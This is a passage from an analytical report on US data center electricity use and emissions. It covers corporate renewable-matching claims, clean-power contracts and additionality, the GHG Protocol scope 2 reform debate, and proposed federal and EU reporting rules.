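Amazon says it "matched 100% of the electricity consumed by its global operations with renewable energy" for three years in a row. It had accountants review the percentage for 2025 (Amazon, 2026), but that figure by itself does not show how much electricity Amazon used or what its local grids emitted.

Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose 34% in 2025, according to Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability. Trellis notes that Amazon doesn't publish separate emissions for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of those emissions came from data centers and how much from warehouses and delivery-van chargers.

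The only estimate for AWS here comes from outside the company. In *The Regional Climate Divide of Data Centers*, a report for Greenpeace, Gröger and Behrens (2026) estimate that AWS emits about 14 million metric tons a year, based on the local grid mix, and call it the largest single emitter among data center operators. That ranking is doubtful because Alphabet's own location-based figure is higher, at 15.1 million. Gröger and Behrens describe their totals as lower bounds, so AWS may still be the largest, but the 14 million estimate doesn't show that it is.

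They also attribute 45% of at least 170 million tons worldwide to Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. That would be about 77 million tons, but if each company emits at most 14 million, the four together emit no more than 56 million. Perhaps the 45% includes leased data centers and the 14 million figure doesn't.

Meta has published electricity use for its individual sites, which is more detailed than Amazon's percentage. But like the other companies' claims, Meta's yearly matching claim doesn't show which plants were running when its sites drew power.

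### Why the study leaves contracts out

Guidi and colleagues state in the June preprint that all their emissions figures are location-based. They say they would count a purchase agreement only if they could independently verify "one-to-one temporal matching" between generation and use, and they don't report that any agreement met this test. To check one, they would need hourly data from both the data center and the power plant.

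The condition is stricter than the team's method, which uses yearly averages and so doesn't match generation to use hour by hour either. A solar-heavy grid can make a data center look cleaner than it is, much as a solar contract can.

A better reason to leave contracts out, which the preprint doesn't give, is that accounting for them consistently would require data on every contract on the grid, not only those of the big technology companies. The study's method divides each plant's output among all customers and counts it only once. If the team assigned a wind farm to one data center because of a contract, it would therefore have to remove that wind farm from every other customer's mix, including those of the other 402 data centers.

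The rule counts wind and solar farms that the companies helped to finance, if the farms generated power in 2023, but it credits their output to every customer in the territory, not only the buyer. A farm that generates 1 TWh a year in a territory that generates 800 TWh adds about an eighth of a percentage point to each customer's renewable share. A company that paid for the farm may reasonably feel that this understates its contribution.

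Gröger and Behrens reject clean-power contracts more bluntly, calling them possible "greenwashing". They argue that the power often can't reach the data center, because the lines lack capacity or the plant is on another continent, and that coal and gas plants fill the gap when there isn't enough sun or wind. Both are fair objections to saying that a data center runs on the purchased power, but they don't show that the purchase had no effect on emissions.

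### Do the purchases add clean power?

The companies' best argument is that their contracts help new solar and wind projects get financed. A developer has to borrow most of the cost of a project before it earns anything, and lenders want to know that someone will buy the output. A 15-year contract with Google or Amazon is about as good a guarantee as a lender can get. If the plant then displaces coal or gas, emissions fall, and the climate effect is the same whether the plant is next to the data center or a thousand miles away.

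Brandt (2026) writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google signed agreements for more than 12 GW of "net-new clean energy" in 2025. Trellis puts Amazon's total at more than 712 projects with 42 GW of capacity. If those 42 GW ran at 30% of capacity on average, they would generate 110 TWh a year, more than the study's 403 data centers use. But many of these plants may not be running yet. Brandt also compares Google's 12 GW with Greece's electricity use, a comparison that applies only "once operational".

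Clean-power contracts add less capacity than they cover, because some of the plants would have found another buyer. Suppose a company's contracts cover 10 TWh a year from new solar farms, and each kilowatt-hour displaces gas power that emits 400 grams of CO2. If none of the farms would exist without the contracts, the contracts avoid 4 million tons a year. If developers would have built 40% of them anyway, the contracts avoid 2.4 million. The company can report the full 10 TWh in either case.

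Unbundled certificates have a weaker claim to adding clean power than long contracts do. If a certificate sells for $2, that income will seldom determine whether a new wind farm that needs $45 per megawatt-hour to repay its loans gets built, especially if nobody has promised to keep buying. A wind farm that opened fifteen years ago would have run without the extra $2. Microsoft's decision to drop certificates supports this view, since the company itself labeled them "non-additional". The nearly tenfold jump in its market-based emissions shows how much the certificates had lowered its figures.

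Research on the US grid also makes it hard to justify giving the companies full credit for their long contracts. In Clemmer and colleagues' model, wind and solar supply nearly 40% of the added electricity because they are the cheapest choice in many places. A contract adds clean power only to the extent that it leads to more than the market would have built anyway. Developers can also add little new capacity by 2030, according to Carter and colleagues' results. If grid connections and construction crews limit what can be built, a new contract may mostly determine which customer gets the power from the next solar farm.

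Neither model compared the same demand with and without the companies' purchases, which would be needed to test corporate contracts directly. The models do show how much the result would depend on place and date. A contract for a wind farm that had failed to find a lender probably reduces emissions by most of what the company claims, while one for a solar farm with several bidders may reduce them very little.

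### Hourly matching or avoided emissions

These doubts have led to a dispute over the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The rules for purchased energy, known as scope 2, date from 2015 and require companies to report both location-based and market-based emissions where contracts exist. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes two proposed changes to the market-based method:

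- **Hourly matching.** A large company could claim clean power only in the hours when the plant generated it.
- **Deliverability.** The plant would have to be somewhere from which its power could plausibly reach the company.

Smaller companies could keep matching annually, and a legacy clause would protect existing long-term contracts. Another proposal would require companies to apply an emission rate for fossil power alone to any unmatched electricity where no residual mix exists.

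That last change could matter a great deal in the United States. In the solar example, the data center has 116,800 MWh unmatched. PJM's fuel-burning plants average about 536 grams per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate the owner would report 62,600 tons. This is more than the 56,400 tons under location-based accounting, even though the owner pays for as much solar power as it uses. (The proposal would also let the owner count its share of clean power from standard utility supply, which would lower the figure.)

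The argument for the stricter rules is that they push companies to buy what a grid with little fossil power needs. Under yearly matching, a company can buy ever more midday solar and never pay for anything that runs at night. Matching by the hour means it also has to look for wind, batteries, nuclear or geothermal power, and to do so on the grids where it operates.

Opponents want companies to get credit for the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever the plants are. This method uses marginal rates, which change the result of the solar example. If gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour respond on both grids, the data center adds 70,000 tons a year and the solar farm avoids the same amount. If the farm is instead on a coal-heavy grid where it avoids 800 grams per kilowatt-hour, it avoids 140,000 tons, twice what the data center adds. On a grid with so much midday solar that another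 farm avoids only 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, it avoids 17,500 tons.

Deliverability rules would discourage the coal-heavy choice, which does the most good in this example. But all three results assume that nobody would have built the farm without the contract, and companies using the avoided-emissions method could not prove that any better than they can now. Hourly matching doesn't prove it either, because a company can match every hour with power from old dams.

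Google favors the hourly approach, at least in its own goals. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that the company aims to run on carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030. Trellis reports that it began using time-based certificates in 2025. Amazon and Meta helped found the Emissions First Partnership, a group of companies that favors counting avoided emissions.

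The public consultation, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026, went badly for hourly matching. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) gives the results:

| Proposal | Responses | For | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly matching | 909 | 22% | 70% (little or no support) | 7% |
| Deliverability | 875 | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Exemption for smaller companies | 748 | 76% | 14% | 9% |
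| Legacy clause for existing contracts | 801 | About 90% | – | – |

Many objectors said hourly matching would raise costs and drive companies out of voluntary clean-power programs. They may be right, but companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the 70% figure partly reflects who would have to do the extra work. According to the GHG Protocol's summary, reporting programs and data providers viewed hourly matching more favorably, and nonprofits and academics were split. On deliverability, the largest share of academics, nonprofits and government bodies was in favor.

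The consultation also covered location-based accounting, the method the study uses. The proposal would require companies to use the most precise free data on their grid, by place and then by time. Of the respondents, 40% supported it and 44% opposed it. If it is adopted, companies with hourly records could report location-based emissions more precisely than the study, which uses yearly averages.

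In July 2026 the board that oversees the standard asked its technical working group to develop several market-based methods, reflecting the different views of how purchases help the climate. GHG Protocol had also planned to invite feedback, alongside the scope 2 consultation, on ways to estimate avoided emissions. Trellis reported that the working group would reconvene in September and that GHG Protocol was reassessing the role these estimates should have.

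Argus Media reports that a joint draft with the International Organization for Standardization is due in the second quarter of 2027, with publication in late 2028. The 2015 rules therefore still apply in late 2026, and claims based on yearly matching will probably continue for at least two more years. In *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight*, Worland (2026) writes that executives who have been talking openly become guarded or go quiet when he raises the subject.

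Some pressure may come sooner from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, reports that new SBTi requirements will make major energy users disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour. A company could presumably still advertise 100% renewable electricity for the year, but it would also have to publish the lower hourly figure.

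### The industry's response to the study

The Associated Press quoted none of the four companies in its report on the study. Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, told the AP that AI will solve data centers' energy problems and that "the fears may be overblown". He did not dispute the electricity or emissions estimates, or argue that the study should have counted clean-power contracts.

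The same report cites the advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation, which says the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose 240% between 2022 and 2025, which would mean it more than tripled. S&P Global says Google's data center use and Microsoft's total use each more than doubled from their 2022 levels, so the group may have meant that use grew to 240% of its 2022 level.

### Does the 54% contradict the 100%?

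The companies' claims, as worded, are compatible with the study's estimate of how much of the data centers' electricity came from fossil fuels. "Matched" means that a company bought as many megawatt-hours of renewable power in a year as it used, and the study didn't examine purchases. The claims also cover worldwide operations, including offices and warehouses, while the study covers 403 US facilities, some of which belong to landlords or serve companies that make no such claim.

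The 54% does contradict a common reading of the companies' claims, that the data centers run on renewable power. Semafor's *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* notes that technology companies are in many cases locked in to the power plants already on the local grid. The companies' own location-based figures are consistent with this. Alphabet's figures work out to about 347 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour worldwide, somewhat more than the 313 grams of CO2 that the study found for its US data centers.

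Google also measures carbon-free power hour by hour on each local grid, counting its own contracts as well as the nuclear, hydro and other clean power already there. S&P Global reports that Google's data centers averaged 65% by this measure in 2025, down from 66% the year before. The study's carbon-free share, which excludes contracts, is 46%. The two figures cover different sites, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure the effect of Google's contracts. Even with contracts included, about a third of the electricity in Google's data centers was not carbon-free in 2025, a year when the company reported 100% renewable matching.

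## What operators must disclose

Operators know how much electricity each of their data centers uses because they pay the bills, but as of early December 2026, no federal rule in force required them to report it. No binding federal energy standard applies to the operation of private data centers either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

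That may change soon. Within three weeks of the Harvard-led study's publication, EIA proposed a yearly survey of data centers, and a new law required the agency to include them in its regular statistics from utilities.

### The proposed federal survey

In an earlier pilot, EIA approached 50 data centers and only nine replied, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three more voluntary pilots, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. The agency's head, Tristan Abbey, wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April that EIA would run a second round in at least three more states, finish both rounds by 30 September, and then develop a mandatory national survey.

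The pilot questions covered yearly electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, PUE, servers and cooling, but no company had to answer all of them.

On 27 November EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every US data center whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and estimates the total cost to operators at about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 per response, so cost is a weak reason to oppose the survey.

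The form would count a campus whose buildings share power and cooling as one facility, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That may be one reason EIA expects only 1,400 responses when one commercial list has 4,283 US data centers. Many of the listed data centers are also probably below the 1 MW threshold.

The notice doesn't specify whether operators would have to reply. Abbey's letter suggests they would, but the new survey is part of EIA's program on commercial buildings, in which building owners have traditionally taken part voluntarily.

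A voluntary survey might not improve on the Harvard-led team's estimate. Suppose the load coefficient varies among the 403 facilities with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the facilities are about the same size. Meter readings from nine randomly chosen facilities would then give the average coefficient to within about 0.1, and the total to within about 14 TWh. That is hardly more precise than the published range of 68 to 99 TWh. Fifty readings would cut the margin to about 6 TWh. But volunteers aren't a random sample, and operators with efficient buildings may be more willing to reply.

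EIA would publish only aggregate results, under a 2018 law that protects the confidentiality of statistical surveys. The first survey, in 2027, would collect data for the previous year, so it won't cover the study's period.

### Reports from utilities, and bills in Congress

Utilities also know how much electricity data centers use, since they read the meters. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act became law on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that the act requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, the yearly survey in which utilities report their electricity sales.

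This change could be more useful to outsiders than the new survey. EIA publishes Form 861 data by utility and by state, so outsiders could compare the results directly with the study's estimates of 21 TWh for Virginia and 11 TWh for Oregon. If a rural utility's territory had only one data center, the utility's figure would reveal that data center's electricity use, unless EIA withheld it.

Grid operators, by contrast, want the information so they can keep the power on. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes a July plan that would let PJM curtail large users' power during shortages. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has since approved a requirement that utilities, including those in PJM, report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads. The median capacity in the Harvard-led study is 36 MW, so more than half of the facilities would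 fall below that threshold unless the registry counts whole campuses.

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the Clean Cloud Act, which Stephen Cohen, a Democrat from Memphis, introduced in the House. According to congress.wiki, the bill would require data centers with more than 100 kW of installed computing equipment to report their location, electricity use, on-site generation and power contracts every year. The utilities that serve them would also have to report.

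| Measure | Who would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EIA pilots | 196 companies, voluntarily, in the first round | Began 25 March 2026, with both rounds due to end by 30 September |
| Form EIA-872 | Data centers of 1 MW or more | Proposed 27 November 2026, open for comment until 26 January 2027 |
| Computing loads in Form 861 | Utilities | Required by a law signed 3 December 2026 |
| Large-load registry | Utilities, for customers of 50 MW or more | Approved by FERC by early December 2026 |
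| Clean Cloud Act (H.R. 6179) | Data centers over 100 kW and their utilities | Introduced 20 November 2025, no further progress by May 2026 |

State rules are piecemeal. Since June 2025, Texas has required customers seeking a new connection of 75 MW or more to tell their utility about their backup generators and any similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state. This helps planners spot duplicate projects, but the public learns very little from it.

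An Oregon law from the same month puts data centers above 20 MW in a separate customer class, so that other customers don't pay for the data centers' grid connections. As a side effect, utilities have to keep separate accounts for that class. The law applies only to investor-owned utilities, and some of the state's biggest data centers buy their electricity from cooperatives or public utilities.

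California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have made data centers report their water use. He was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules on the industry before the state understood how they would affect businesses and their customers.

### The European Union's scheme

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators to report every year on any data center with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, half of EIA's proposed threshold. Data centers used only for defense or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024.

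Operators report the electricity used by the whole facility and by the computers alone. The ratio of the two is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). They also report installed computing power, floor area, water use, reused heat, and renewable energy, separating what they generate on site from what they buy through contracts or certificates. They don't report hourly load.

The public sees much less than operators report. The EU's database shows totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole, and the rules keep figures for individual data centers confidential. The directive requires operators to publish information about their own sites, but it exempts trade secrets, so they can easily justify publishing little.

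Only a little over a third of eligible data centers reported in the first round, according to the European Commission's first assessment in 2025. That is about twice the response rate of EIA's early pilot but low for a legal requirement, which suggests that mandatory surveys achieve little without enforcement.

devtake's *US government is about to make data centers show their power bills* raises the question of whether EIA will adopt the EU's measures of energy and water efficiency. Using the same definitions would at least make the two sets of totals comparable.

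### The case for secrecy, and the replies

Operators' main argument against disclosure is that it would help competitors. A building's power capacity indicates how much computing it can hold. If each AI chip needs 1.5 kW, including its share of the server, a building with 20 MW for computers can run about 13,000 chips. A rival who knew the power capacity of every site, and how fast it was growing, could work out where a company was expanding and perhaps what it could offer customers.

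Meta and Microsoft are direct competitors, and both have published yearly electricity use for individual sites. That makes it hard to argue that a yearly total is too sensitive to publish.

The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to stop *The Oregonian* from obtaining figures on Google's water use, arguing that they were a trade secret. The city dropped the case in late 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Google now publishes its water use by data center location.

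Security is a better reason for withholding a map of a building's power lines and backup systems, which could help an attacker, than for withholding its yearly electricity use, which wouldn't. Anyone can already find most large data centers in commercial directories or aerial images.

Landlords have a further reason not to publish electricity data, because they owe their tenants confidentiality. If one cloud company leases a whole building, publishing the meter reading reveals that company's electricity use. Readers could learn little about any one tenant from the total for a building with fifty.

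Developers also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements while they negotiate over land, power and tax breaks. The developers worry that landowners will raise prices or that a competitor will take the site. Those concerns are fair before a purchase but largely disappear afterward, when residents may already have missed the chance to object. Tech Jacks Solutions mentions a push in Congress for more transparency about such agreements, one of several proposals that had not become law as of June 2026.

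Campaigners mostly argue that secrecy costs other people money. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes in *Information is Power* (2026) that uncertainty forces grid operators into "conservative, costly planning assumptions". If planners don't know whether a 100 MW connection will carry 50 MW or 95 MW, they have to prepare for 95 MW, and other customers may pay for power plants and lines that nobody needs. ARI wants Congress to make EIA set up mandatory, standardized reporting.

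ARI also points out that estimates of the electricity used by one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. This is a weaker argument for reporting by site, because a building's meter doesn't show how many queries its computers answered. Companies would have to disclose the number of queries separately.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley want the data partly to hold companies to their promises. On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need and to pay for grid upgrades. Warren's office argues in a letter that checking whether they keep the pledge requires mandatory yearly reporting.

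EIA's proposed survey wouldn't show whether a particular company kept its promise, because it would yield a national total and the confidentiality law restricts the individual replies to statistical purposes. The senators' argument therefore requires either published figures for each company or a regulator with access to the replies.

Operators have a weak case for keeping yearly electricity use secret, especially if the figures are released several months after the year ends. They have a stronger case for withholding live hourly data, which could reveal when a company starts a large AI training run.

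### Four measurements that would replace the assumptions

The Harvard-led team had to assume or buy most of its inputs. Four measurements would replace them:

| Measurement | What it would replace | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Metered yearly electricity by site | The load coefficient | Which power plants supplied it |
| Rated capacity, for the facility and for its computers | Baxtel's capacities and the six modeled ones | How hard each building runs |
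| On-site generation, by fuel | The assumption that all electricity comes from the grid | The grid's own mix |
| Hourly load | The use of one yearly average mix | What would have happened without the data center |

**Metered electricity use** would improve the estimate most, because meter readings already account for half-empty buildings, partial years of operation and oversized equipment. Readings for all 403 facilities would replace the published range with a single figure. That figure would still exclude the 272 facilities that the team left out, and including them would require a complete list of facilities.

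If operators disclosed **rated capacity**, researchers could check whether Baxtel's megawatt figures include cooling. Once meter readings exist, researchers don't need capacity to calculate the past year's total, but forecasters still need it to estimate how much electricity a new building will use.

Figures for **on-site generation** matter most for emissions. For example, a data center in PJM might use 0.2 TWh a year and get half of it from its own gas turbines, which emit 500 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. It would emit about 82,000 tons, but the study's method would assign it 64,000. EIA asked about on-site generation in its pilots. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) explains that such questions would distinguish grid power from power a data center generates itself.

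Disclosing **hourly load** would probably change the national emissions estimate least. Suppose a grid emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour for twelve daytime hours and 400 at night. A data center that uses 0.2 TWh at a constant rate accounts for 60,000 tons. One that uses 60% of its electricity in the daytime accounts for 56,000 tons, or 7% less. But hourly data would be essential for checking a company's claim to run on clean power around the clock, and for working out which power plants increase their output when a data center adds to demand.

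Utilities already have much of this information, because they usually bill large customers for peak demand as well as total use, and meters record both.
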